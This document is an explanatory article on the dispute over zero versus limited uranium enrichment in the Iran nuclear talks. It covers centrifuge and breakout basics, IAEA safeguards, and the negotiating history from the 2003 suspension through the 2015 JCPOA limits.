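# Zero Enrichment or Limited Enrichment: The Central Dispute in the Iran Nuclear Talks

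## What enrichment is and why a limit on it is hard to set

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. This makes the metal usable as reactor fuel and, at much higher levels, as the core of a nuclear weapon. Since 2003, Iran and the states negotiating with it have disagreed over whether Iran may enrich any uranium on its own soil. For most of the talks since 2025, the United States, with Israel's support, has demanded that Iran stop permanently (zero enrichment). Iran wants to keep an enrichment programme. The 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), allowed it one within agreed limits and under inspection (capped enrichment).

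The question is still open. On 18 June 2026 the two governments signed an interim agreement, the Islamabad memorandum, to end the war that began with US and Israeli attacks on 28 February. It gave them until 17 August to settle the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions, but they made too little progress for a deal, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) quotes a senior source as saying that in November Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the sides could find a fair formula on enrichment as part of a wider agreement. The American demand has also been unclear. In October Vice President JD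 Vance asked for a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, and Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) left open whether he was backing away from the demand for zero enrichment or describing preliminary steps.

### How a centrifuge plant works

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons that split other nuclei. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, and a practical bomb needs a far higher share.

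The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so a plant has to separate them by their very small difference in mass. It uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine that operators can handle as a gas. Fluorine has only one natural isotope, so any difference in mass between two UF6 molecules comes from the uranium, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains. The gas flows into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder with a rotor that spins at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235.

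A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade, in which each machine passes its richer gas forward to the next and its poorer gas back to the one before. The same machines can make reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how the operator connects them, according to the Federation's *Gas Centrifuge Technology*. An inspector cannot tell what a centrifuge is for by examining it alone, and has to look at the piping, the gas that comes out and where that gas goes.

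### Purity levels and the work behind them

A handful of percentages recur throughout the dispute.

| Share of uranium-235 | Use | Place in the dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | The starting material |
| 3.67% | Power-reactor fuel | The JCPOA's ceiling |
| About 5% | Fuel for most modern power reactors | The usual upper end of power-reactor fuel |
| 20% | Fuel for research reactors | The IAEA's dividing line between low and highly enriched uranium |
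| 60% | Enough for a heavy, inefficient weapon | The highest level Iran is known to have produced |
| About 90% | Nuclear weapons | "Weapons-grade" |

Enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to enrich it to 90%. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), which combine the amount of uranium a plant processes with how far the plant enriches it. They rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a plant has done 71% of the work needed for 93% uranium by the time its product reaches 5%, and 97% by the time it reaches 60%. The same method gives about 90% for uranium at 20%.

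Enrichment consists mostly of removing uranium-238, and most of that removal happens early. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 20% contains only four. A plant therefore has much less gas to handle as enrichment rises. By Holdren's figures, producing one kilogram of 93% uranium takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium, 19.7 kilograms of 5% material, or 1.55 kilograms of 60% material. A store of ordinary reactor fuel is therefore a large head start on a weapon if its owner still has it as gas and has centrifuges to enrich it further.

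A power reactor also needs far more enrichment than a bomb. Fueling a large reactor takes about 146,000 SWU a year. A simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, takes about 10,000 SWU, and an implosion bomb, which squeezes the uranium with explosives, takes about half that. Holdren puts Iran's capacity before the strikes of June 2025 at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its one power reactor, but even the lower figure was enough for about six gun-type bombs a year. No cap can therefore be high enough to supply a power reactor and too low to supply a bomb. Any cap that leaves Iran a working enrichment plant has to rely on inspection and on the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

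### Breakout, the covert route and what remains

The standard measure of that time is breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It depends on the capacity of the centrifuges and on the amount and purity of the uranium already stockpiled (the calculation is in a later section). It excludes the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, for which Holdren cites estimates from a month to a year. During the JCPOA talks, breakout time served as an unclassified stand-in for Iran's weapons capability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

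The estimate assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, in view of the inspectors, so it left out a major possibility, the covert route, in which a state makes weapons-grade uranium at hidden sites. The US government has in the past judged this route more likely for Iran, though it is unclear whether it still does. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither Washington nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has publicly described evidence of secret Iranian production. Enriching enough uranium for a bomb does not require a conspicuous plant. Holdren estimates that the electricity for one gun-type bomb would cost $100,000 to $150,000 at American industrial prices, using modern commercial centrifuges, which are better than Iran's.

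Residual capability here means the machines, material and knowledge that a state keeps under an agreement and could use to make weapons. Inspectors can count machines and weigh material. Knowledge is harder to limit because no agreement can remove it. After 2019 Iran gained experience with more advanced centrifuges, and State Department officials later concluded that returning to the JCPOA's limits would no longer restore the one-year breakout time that negotiators had designed them to provide.

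### The sites, the reactors and the parties

Iran's main enrichment site is Natanz, in the centre of the country. Fordow, a smaller plant, lies inside a mountain near Qom. Isfahan, which has a network of tunnels, is the main site for conversion, the chemical step that turns uranium into UF6. In a 12-day campaign in June 2025, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports an IAEA estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the campaign began.

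A further enrichment plant may exist at Isfahan. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. US and Iranian officials have said during 2026 that Iran has not resumed enrichment. The current dispute is therefore about what Iran may do later and the material it already has.

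Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, is Iran's only working nuclear power station. Russia supplies its fuel and takes it back after use, so Bushehr does not currently need Iranian enrichment. The Tehran Research Reactor, a small, old reactor that makes medical isotopes, runs on fuel enriched to about 20%, which gave Iran a civil reason to enrich to that level. Holdren thinks Iran most likely built its enrichment plants for several reasons: to have the option of making weapons, to guard against Russia cutting off fuel, and to make a start on fuelling future reactors.

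Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, began the talks with Iran in 2003. The P5+1, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) plus Germany, later negotiated the JCPOA. Israel has never been a party to the talks, but it regards an Iranian bomb as a threat to its existence and has twice gone to war over the programme. Since 2025 the main negotiation has been between the United States and Iran, largely through intermediaries. Oman carried messages in 2025, and Pakistan brokered the ceasefire of April 2026 and hosted the talks that followed. Qatar has also acted as a go-between.

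### The treaty and the inspectors

Iran belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under Article I, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states acquire them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept inspection of their peaceful nuclear work. In return, they get access to civil nuclear technology and a promise in Article VI that all parties will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

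Article IV contains the civil half of the treaty's bargain, and both sides of the Iranian dispute cite it. It provides that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of every member to study, produce and use nuclear energy peacefully. The right applies "without discrimination", but members must exercise it in keeping with the first two articles (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The treaty does not contain the word "enrichment", and a later section discusses whether Article IV confers a right to enrich. Article X makes a limit harder to set, because a member may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and any plant it built lawfully as a member would remain.

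Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under an ordinary (comprehensive) safeguards agreement, a state reports the location, composition and amount of all its nuclear material, and the design of its facilities. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) Basics* explains that inspectors then check those reports, chiefly at the places the state has declared. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the original rule on declaring new facilities required notice only 180 days before nuclear material entered them. The version in use since the 1990s requires design information as soon as a government decides to build.

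Iraq exposed a weakness in this system by running a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked only what it had declared. In 1997 the IAEA responded by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. A state that accepts it must report on its whole fuel cycle, including uranium mines, trade in nuclear equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may also visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, in which traces of uranium can reveal past work. According to the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*, the purpose is to give much greater assurance that a country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The protocol is thus the means of detecting a covert programme, while ordinary safeguards are well suited to detecting a breakout at a declared plant.

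Iran has been subject only to ordinary safeguards since February 2021, and since June 2025 it has not fully complied with even those. It has not let inspectors back into any of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed that month. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States and the E3 accused Tehran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November 2026.

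### Four things to limit and three kinds of zero

"Limited enrichment" can mean a limit on purity, centrifuges, the stockpile or research. The JCPOA was right to restrict all four, since each limit is weak without the others.

Even if a state never enriches above 5%, it can stockpile enough uranium to have done most of the separative work for many bombs. A stockpile limit addresses this. The JCPOA's limit was 300 kilograms of UF6 at 3.67%, small enough that a breakout would have had to start almost from scratch. The speed of a breakout would then depend on the type of centrifuges as well as their number. Holdren estimates that Iran's oldest centrifuges deliver 0.8 to 1 SWU a year and its newest 6 to 10, so a limit of a thousand machines could allow roughly 1,000 SWU a year or 10,000. A useful limit therefore has to specify both. Limits on research are meant to slow the development of better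 centrifuges. Unlike breaches of the other limits, a breach of these can't be reversed, because Iran's engineers would still know how to build the new machines after Iran scrapped them.

Negotiators must also agree on how long each limit lasts. A limit's expiry date is called its sunset. The JCPOA's limits on capacity and stockpile were due to start expiring in January 2026.

"Zero" is no more precise. Its mildest form is a suspension, in which Iran stops its centrifuges for a stated or open period but keeps the machines and its claim to a right to restart them. Under a permanent ban, Iran would give up that claim and promise never to enrich on its own soil. Unless the agreement went further, Iran could still keep its centrifuges, workshops and stock of UF6, and a government that later broke the promise could resume enrichment quickly. Dismantlement would require Iran to give up or destroy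 the machines and plants, and perhaps the factories that make centrifuge parts. Resuming enrichment would then take longer whatever the legal position, but dismantlement does not by itself settle whether Iran may one day rebuild.

A deal can combine these. The guarantees Washington was seeking in November 2026, as Webindia123 relayed them, amount to a ban and removal of the stockpile. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the 60% uranium but refused to send it abroad. The halt in force at the end of 2026 is none of the three. Bombing damaged the known plants, Iran has promised nothing permanent, and inspectors have been unable to establish how many centrifuges survive.

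## From a demand for suspension to an agreed cap, 2003–2015

The first European demand was only for a pause in enrichment. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed a secret plant at Natanz, and in February 2003 Iran told the IAEA that the plant was for enrichment and would hold more than 50,000 centrifuges. Over the following months Iran gave inspectors a series of inaccurate answers about its earlier nuclear work. The United States wanted the IAEA's board to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Britain, France and Germany tried to bargain with Iran instead. They doubted that the Council could act credibly unless all the key states on the board backed the report, according to a 2007 memorandum to Parliament from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office.

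### A suspension with no end date

The three foreign ministers met Hassan Rouhani, then secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, in Tehran on 21 October 2003. They wanted Iran to stop all "enrichment-related" work, which includes building centrifuges as well as running them. Rouhani agreed only to suspend enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel) "as defined by the IAEA". Iran also agreed to sign the Additional Protocol and to apply it before ratification. In return, the E3 recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy, said the IAEA board should be able to resolve the immediate situation, and offered the prospect of easier access to technology later. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *Tehran Declaration* (2003) has the full text.

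Neither side wrote down how long the suspension would last. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, regards this as the flaw in the deal. In *Tale of a Missed Opportunity*, he recalls that the Iranians avoided a date because they hoped to resume work as soon as the danger of a Security Council referral had passed, and the E3 avoided one because they wanted the suspension to last indefinitely. He thinks they should have tied the suspension to the completion of the IAEA's investigation under the Additional Protocol. Five days after the meeting, an Iranian spokesman said Iran would end the suspension whenever it felt this was necessary, according to Dawn's *Iran suspends enrichment* (2003).

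The two sides spent most of 2004 arguing over what Iran had suspended. Iran's first definition, in December 2003, left out the manufacture of centrifuge parts and the assembly and testing of machines. A second, in February 2004, included nearly all of that work. Iran then ran tests at its Isfahan conversion plant, producing about 30 kilograms of UF6 gas. When the IAEA's board objected in June, Rouhani announced that Iran would resume making and assembling centrifuges. By September it had begun converting 37 tonnes of uranium concentrate at Isfahan. Iran maintained that the IAEA's secretariat had originally excluded the conversion plant from any definition of enrichment-related activity. According to the Foreign Office, Iran itself had told the agency in November 2003 that the suspension covered UF6 production.

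The Paris Agreement of 15 November 2004 settled the scope of the suspension by listing the activities it covered. Iran would stop making, importing, assembling, testing or operating centrifuges, as well as "all tests or production at any uranium conversion installation". The E3 accepted in writing that this was "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". According to the text in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Paris Agreement* (2004), the suspension would last while the parties negotiated a long-term agreement. That agreement would include "objective guarantees" that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful and "firm guarantees" of nuclear, technological and economic cooperation.

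The parties had not agreed on what "objective guarantee" meant. Kerr, in *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program*, reported within weeks that the European governments believed only a total end to Iran's fuel production would be enough. One European diplomat told him the Europeans hoped Iran would eventually dismantle its facilities, which would require inducements because it went beyond anything the IAEA required. Iran's foreign ministry said permanent suspension was not negotiable, and Iranian officials thought inspection could provide the guarantee. BASIC (2018), a British security think tank, identifies the phrase "objective guarantee" as the main obstacle in the whole negotiation.

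The phrase allowed both sides to sign, but it gave the E3 a reason to prolong the talks and Iran a reason to hurry them, because enrichment would stay at zero while they lasted. Iran later accused the Europeans of drawing out the talks until cessation became a fait accompli. Jenkins's account of what the E3 wanted in 2003 suggests that the accusation was largely fair. Iran also had tactical reasons for suspending enrichment. The Arms Control Association reported in 2005 that, according to Rouhani, the aim from the beginning had been to keep the file away from the Security Council. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Examination of Witnesses* (2007), Antony Phillipson, a British official, said Rouhani had been explicit that Iran could accept suspension because it was able to go on perfecting other parts of the programme.

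### Iran's offer of a small programme

On 23 March 2005 Iran proposed its own version of objective guarantees. The terms appear in a diplomatic note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 1 August 2005 received from the Permanent Mission* (2005). Iran would enrich only to low levels and would limit the programme to the contingency fuel needs of its power reactors. It would turn all enriched uranium into fuel rods immediately, so that no gas would be left to enrich further, and it would not reprocess used fuel. Inspectors would be continuously present at the conversion and enrichment plants. Work would restart in phases, beginning with the least sensitive.

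The note doesn't specify a number of centrifuges, but Arms Control Today's *U.S. Offer Fails to End EU-Iran Impasse* reported that Iranian diplomats had informally suggested a monitored plant of about 3,000. At the time, Iran had a pilot plant of 164 centrifuges and plans for more than 50,000. Iran repeated the 3,000 figure in a framework it presented on 29 April. In July Rouhani sent a more modest proposal, under which the Isfahan plant would run at low capacity, import its feed material and export its product. Meanwhile, the parties would negotiate a limited first operation at Natanz or let the IAEA design one. Talks on full-scale operation would continue, on the premise that output would match the needs of Iran's reactors.

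Hossein Mousavian, one of Iran's negotiators, went further in private. According to Inter Press Service, he wrote in his memoir that he had offered a German counterpart a plan that Iran's leaders had not yet approved. Iran would run about 3,000 centrifuges at Natanz and export all the uranium they enriched while talks on a final compromise continued for up to a year.

The E3 refused for several reasons. They wrote in a memorandum circulated by the IAEA (2005) that the March proposals rested on an early return to producing fissile material that had no comprehensible civilian use. This was a fair objection, since Russia had contracted to fuel Bushehr and Iran had no other power reactor near completion. An American official worried that even a monitored plant would teach Iranian engineers skills they could use in a secret one. Washington believed that Iran had not yet learned to run centrifuges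 for sustained periods, so a small plant would have been valuable to Iran for the practice alone.

Analysts also disputed how dangerous 3,000 centrifuges would be. Lewis (2005), in *Iran Offer at Informal Steering Committee Meeting*, cited an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that they could make enough highly enriched uranium for two to three bombs a year. Holdren later put the machines' output much lower, at 0.8 to 1 SWU a year each. At that rate, 3,000 centrifuges would have needed roughly twenty months to two years to produce the material for one implosion bomb from natural uranium. In 2005, however, nobody outside Iran knew how well its centrifuges would work, and Iran meant the 3,000 to be the first stage of a much larger plant.

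European diplomats told the journalist Andrew Beatty that they were seriously considering the offer, though one source insisted that the only objective guarantee was for Iran to give up the fuel cycle (the chain of steps that turns uranium ore into reactor fuel). According to Iran's note, one of the three European governments, which it does not name, was willing to let the IAEA design the limits, but the other two did not agree. Mousavian blames Washington, recalling that the French ambassador told him enrichment in Iran was an American red line that the Europeans could not cross. Jack Straw, Britain's foreign secretary in 2005, later gave a similar explanation, according to openDemocracy's *US scuppered deal with Iran in 2005, says then British Foreign Minister*. Jenkins has attributed the aversion to the West as a whole, telling Fair Observer that "the West did not want Iran to have an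 enrichment capability". He supported suspension at the time because he believed Iran wanted a bomb, but has since changed his mind.

### The European offer of August 2005

On 5 August 2005 the E3 proposed their own long-term agreement, which amounted to zero enrichment in exchange for fuel. Its central clause, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 8 August 2005 received from the Resident Representatives* (2005), would have required Iran to make "a binding commitment not to pursue fuel cycle activities" beyond building and running light-water reactors, the common type fuelled by low-enriched uranium. Iran would also have had to commit to staying in the NPT permanently, ratify the Additional Protocol by the end of the year, return all its used fuel to the suppliers and stop building a heavy-water reactor at Arak, a type well suited to producing plutonium.

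To address Iran's fear that a supplier might cut it off, the Europeans offered to help set up a fuel reserve in a third country to cover five years of deliveries, and a procedure for finding another supplier if the first one failed for political reasons. They also offered political support for Iran's entry to the World Trade Organization, a trade agreement with the European Union, and a declaration that Europe regarded Iran as a long-term source of oil and gas.

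The parties would review the agreement every ten years, but any change needed the explicit agreement of both sides. If the E3 were still dissatisfied in 2015 or 2025, the prohibition would stay in force. The E3 were therefore asking Iran for a commitment with no expiry date.

Iran rejected the proposal within days as "an insult on the Iranian nation". Its full reply is in the Acronym Institute's *E3 Proposal to Iran, August 5, 2005* (2005). Iran wrongly complained that the E3 had never used the term "objective guarantees", which appears in the proposal's preamble. Its complaint that the E3 had promised little was better founded. On nuclear technology, for example, the E3 undertook only "not to impede" Iran's participation in open tenders, and did not commit to supplying anything. John Horam, a British MP, later quoted an unnamed EU diplomat who had described the package as a lot of gift wrapping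 around a pretty empty box. Kim Howells, the minister appearing before him, called it perfectly reasonable.

Better incentives might not have changed the outcome. On 1 August, before it saw the offer, Iran wrote that no incentive would be enough for it to compromise its right to all aspects of peaceful nuclear technology. It had already announced that it would restart the Isfahan conversion plant, and it did so on 8 August. The talks then ended, although the centrifuges at Natanz stayed idle until early 2006.

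### The Security Council makes suspension mandatory

Russia proposed a compromise that autumn. Iran would keep its conversion plant, export the product and take a share in an enrichment plant in Russia, but would have no centrifuges at home. Several later proposals have returned to this idea. Iran rejected the offer in March 2006. By then it had broken the IAEA's seals at Natanz, and the agency's board had voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council.

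The United States then agreed to support a new offer and to join the talks if Iran suspended enrichment. In return, Russia and China agreed to back a binding resolution if Iran refused. The June 2006 offer was more generous than the one made in 2005. Under the proposal published by the United Nations (2006), the six powers would help build modern light-water reactors, supply a five-year fuel reserve and suspend the Council's discussion of Iran. Iran could also become a partner in an international enrichment plant in Russia. In exchange, Iran would halt enrichment under a moratorium that the parties would later review. Iran did not reply until 22 August, when it refused to accept suspension as a condition for starting talks.

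The Council had already adopted resolution 1696 on 31 July by 14 votes to 1, with Qatar voting against. The resolution demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, including research, and gave it a month to comply, as the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) reports. The E3 had agreed in Paris that the suspension was voluntary, but the resolution made it an obligation under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind states in the interest of peace.

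Iran kept enriching uranium, and on 23 December 2006 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1737, which extended the demand for suspension to heavy-water projects and imposed the first UN sanctions. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the sanctions blocked trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and froze the assets of people and organisations involved in the programme.

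The Security Council never demanded the permanent ban on enrichment that the E3 had sought in 2005. In both resolutions it asked for a suspension with no fixed end date, to last until the Council and the IAEA were satisfied. Governments that wanted zero enrichment could support this wording, as could those that expected Iran to enrich again one day. Under Resolution 1737, the Council would suspend sanctions if Iran suspended enrichment and reprocessing, and would end them once Iran had met the demands of the Council and the IAEA's board.

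### Talks while the centrifuges ran

Suspension was now also a condition for formal negotiations. Howells denied this when Horam put it to him in November 2007, then turned to Phillipson, who confirmed it. Phillipson said that enrichment was the point at which outside powers could interrupt Iran's progress towards a weapons capability, and that nobody had confidence in the programme's purpose. Horam replied that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad could not suspend without losing face. The condition also had a practical weakness, because if Iran refused to suspend, its engineers kept working and no formal talks took place.

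The six powers loosened their demand for suspension in June 2008. Under a proposed "freeze for freeze", Iran would stop adding centrifuges for six weeks and the powers would stop pursuing new sanctions while the two sides held preliminary talks. Formal negotiations still required full suspension, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Presented With Revamped Incentives*. But this was the first time the six had offered to discuss the programme while Iran's existing centrifuges kept running. They also said that once Iran had restored confidence, they would treat its programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT. An American representative attended the talks for the first time in Geneva that July, but Iran handed over a paper that contained no nuclear steps, and the meeting was inconclusive.

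President Barack Obama dropped the precondition altogether in 2009. According to the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013*, the other five powers welcomed the change in April and invited Iran to talks. Iran replied in September but did not address the nuclear issue.

The Tehran Research Reactor was running short of fuel, which provided a more concrete opening. Under an American proposal, Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of its low-enriched uranium, about 80% of its stock, abroad in one shipment before the end of 2009. Russia would enrich it further, to about 20%, yielding some 120 kilograms, and France would make that into fuel for the reactor about a year later. The swap would have removed most of the material Iran could use for a quick breakout, without requiring it to stop any centrifuges.

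Iranian officials accepted the arrangement in principle on 1 October but then backed away. Many prominent politicians attacked it, partly to damage Ahmadinejad. Iran would also have had to hand over its uranium roughly a year before it received any fuel. The six powers offered to let the IAEA hold the uranium in a third country in the meantime. Iran suggested sending it in stages, or exchanging 400 kilograms on the Iranian island of Kish. Either option would have kept most of the stock in Iran for longer. In February 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to 20% itself, saying the reactor needed the fuel.

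Brazil and Turkey revived the swap that spring. In the Tehran Declaration of 17 May 2010, Iran agreed to place 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium in Turkey within a month, and the three countries recalled the right of every NPT member to the fuel cycle, "including enrichment activities". Obama had written to the Brazilian and Turkish leaders in April that exporting this quantity would build confidence. France, Russia and the United States nonetheless rejected the declaration on 9 June. They objected mainly that Iran's stock had grown, so 1,200 kilograms was now a smaller share of it, and that the declaration did not address enrichment to 20%. Both objections were sound, although Obama's letter had given the mediators good reason to expect a different answer. The Security Council imposed further sanctions the same day.

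By 2011 the dispute was moving from whether Iran enriched uranium to how much. Russia proposed a four-step plan in which Iran would first confine enrichment to Natanz, then cap it at 5%, and finally suspend it for three months. Suspension had previously been a condition for talks. In 2012 the P5+1 asked Iran to stop enriching to 20%, send that material abroad and close Fordow, but did not demand that it first stop enriching to lower levels. Iran wanted the P5+1 to begin by recognising its right to enrich. In April 2013 the P5+1 softened the terms again, asking Iran to suspend operations at Fordow and ship out only part of the 20% uranium. Iran was prepared to suspend 20% enrichment if the P5+1 lifted all sanctions and recognised its nuclear rights.

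### "Mutually defined" enrichment

On 24 November 2013, after secret American–Iranian talks in Oman, Iran and the P5+1 agreed in Geneva to the Joint Plan of Action, an interim deal initially lasting six months. Iran continued enriching uranium up to 5% but stopped enriching above that level, agreed to dilute or convert its 20% uranium, and installed no more centrifuges. In return, it received limited sanctions relief.

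The more important concession was that zero enrichment was no longer the declared goal of the negotiation. For the final deal, the parties foresaw "a mutually defined enrichment programme with practical limits and transparency measures". Its parameters were to be consistent with "practical needs", and its limits on scale, purity, location and stocks would last for an agreed period. After that, the other parties would treat Iran like any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, as they had offered in 2008.

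The P5+1 accepted that there would be an enrichment programme, and Iran accepted, by agreeing that it would be "mutually defined", that it would not decide the programme's size alone. The wording left open whether Iran had a right to enrich. Rouhani, by then president, announced that the powers had recognised Iran's nuclear rights. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said the same day that the document recognised no right to enrichment. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, had told senators in October that Article IV of the NPT does not mention enrichment. Kerry's reading fits the text better, because a state does not normally need the other side's agreement on the size of something it holds by right. Still, Iran had obtained in practice much of what recognition would have given it.

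The two sides argued over the meaning of "practical needs" for the following eighteen months. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, and the P5+1 wanted it to keep only a fraction of them. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, said in 2014 that Iran was "not going to redefine our practical needs", as quoted in ZNetwork's *Zarif Reveals Iran's Proposal for Ensuring Against Breakout*. That July the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, put Iran's eventual requirement at 190,000 SWU a year, a plausible figure for fuelling one large reactor with some margin. Iran was calculating what it would need if it did not depend on Russia. The P5+1 pointed out that Russia was already supplying Bushehr's fuel, so the present need was close to nothing.

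### Why officials conceded enrichment

American officials mostly gave a practical reason for accepting limited enrichment. William Burns, who led the secret talks, argued in *The Fruits of Diplomacy With Iran*, an April 2015 New York Times article, that Iran would have no enrichment in a perfect world, but that nobody could wish or bomb away what it had learned. Robert Einhorn, a State Department adviser on proliferation until 2013, made a similar argument in *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, a March 2014 Brookings Institution paper. He would have preferred a ban but thought that Iran would not accept one, and that tight limits could still give others time to respond to a breakout.

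Kerry had reached this position much earlier and for a different reason. As a senator in June 2009, he told the Financial Times that the Bush administration's insistence on no enrichment had been "ridiculous" and that Iran had a right to enrich for peaceful purposes. This is hard to reconcile with his November 2013 statement. He may have changed his mind about the law, but as secretary of state he also had to avoid setting a precedent for other countries that might want centrifuges.

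Gary Samore, the White House coordinator on weapons of mass destruction until 2013, put more weight on bargaining. In August 2015 he resigned as president of United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group that opposed the JCPOA, because he supported the deal. He said that Obama had created economic leverage and traded it for Iranian nuclear concessions. Burns held that Iranian know-how had made zero enrichment unattainable, whereas Samore's explanation leaves critics more room to ask whether the same leverage could have won more concessions.

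The two governments also disagree about when the concession came. Khamenei said in June 2015 that the Americans had sent word through a regional leader, while Ahmadinejad was still president, that they would recognise Iran as a nuclear power. Burns gives a narrower account in his memoir, *The Back Channel*. In Oman in March 2013, he told the Iranians that Washington was willing to explore whether and how a limited enrichment programme could form part of a final agreement, if Iran accepted strict constraints. Both men may be describing the same signals. Khamenei had a domestic reason to present the talks as a response to an American retreat, and Burns had a reason to show that any concession he made was conditional.

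Iranian officials also had concessions to explain. Rouhani campaigned in 2013 on the argument that centrifuges should turn but that the wheels of industry should turn too, so he could accept fewer machines, provided that some kept running and the sanctions ended. Zarif and Mousavian saw the deal as confirmation that the West could have had a limited programme years earlier. Phillipson's testimony is evidence against the simplest version of that claim, since it suggests that Rouhani's team used the first suspension partly to gain time. But a government can stall and still be willing to settle, and the written offers of 2005 were detailed enough that the E3 could have tested them.

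### The limits of 2015

Iran and the P5+1 concluded the JCPOA on 14 July 2015. Most of its enrichment limits began on 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps the deal required.

| Subject | Limit | Due to expire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centrifuges | 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) machines enriching uranium, all at Natanz | January 2026 |
| Purity | 3.67% uranium-235 | January 2031 |
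| Stockpile | 300 kilograms of UF6 at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | January 2031 |
| Fordow | No enrichment, enrichment research or nuclear material | January 2031 |
| Research using uranium | Four advanced centrifuge models only, without accumulating enriched uranium | January 2026, with some easing from July 2024 |

By Holdren's figures for the IR-1, the permitted machines could deliver about 4,000 to 5,000 SWU a year, some 3% of what a large power reactor needs. The negotiators had chosen the number of machines, together with the stockpile limit, to give the one-year breakout time. The JCPOA allowed more centrifuges than the 3,000 or so that the E3 had declined in 2005. But Iran's earlier offer was somewhat less restrictive than those numbers suggest, because Iran had then wanted to move on to full-scale operation, whereas the JCPOA barred it from expanding for ten years.

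Iran could keep its surplus centrifuges. It moved them and their piping into storage under IAEA monitoring, and could use them to replace broken ones. Fordow kept 1,044 centrifuges, some for making non-radioactive isotopes and the rest idle. This let Iran's leaders say they had closed no site, but also left equipment inside the mountain that they could later put back into use.

The research limits were the first to loosen. After eight years Iran could start making two advanced centrifuges, the IR-6 and IR-8, at up to 200 of each a year, without rotors. Six months later it could test up to 30 of each with uranium. When the ten-year limits expired, Iran was to follow a growth plan it had submitted to the IAEA, but until 2031 it could still enrich only to 3.67% and only at Natanz. It could therefore have had a more capable plant, though still a small stockpile, for the last five years of the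 cap.

The Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. Resolutions 1696 and 1737 lapsed in January 2016, when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the first steps the deal required, and this ended Iran's legal obligation to suspend enrichment. Resolution 2231 also contained a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring the earlier resolutions if Iran seriously failed to meet its commitments. If the deal ran its full course, the other parties would treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT, with no special limit on how much uranium it enriched.

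## The return of the zero-enrichment demand, 2018–2026

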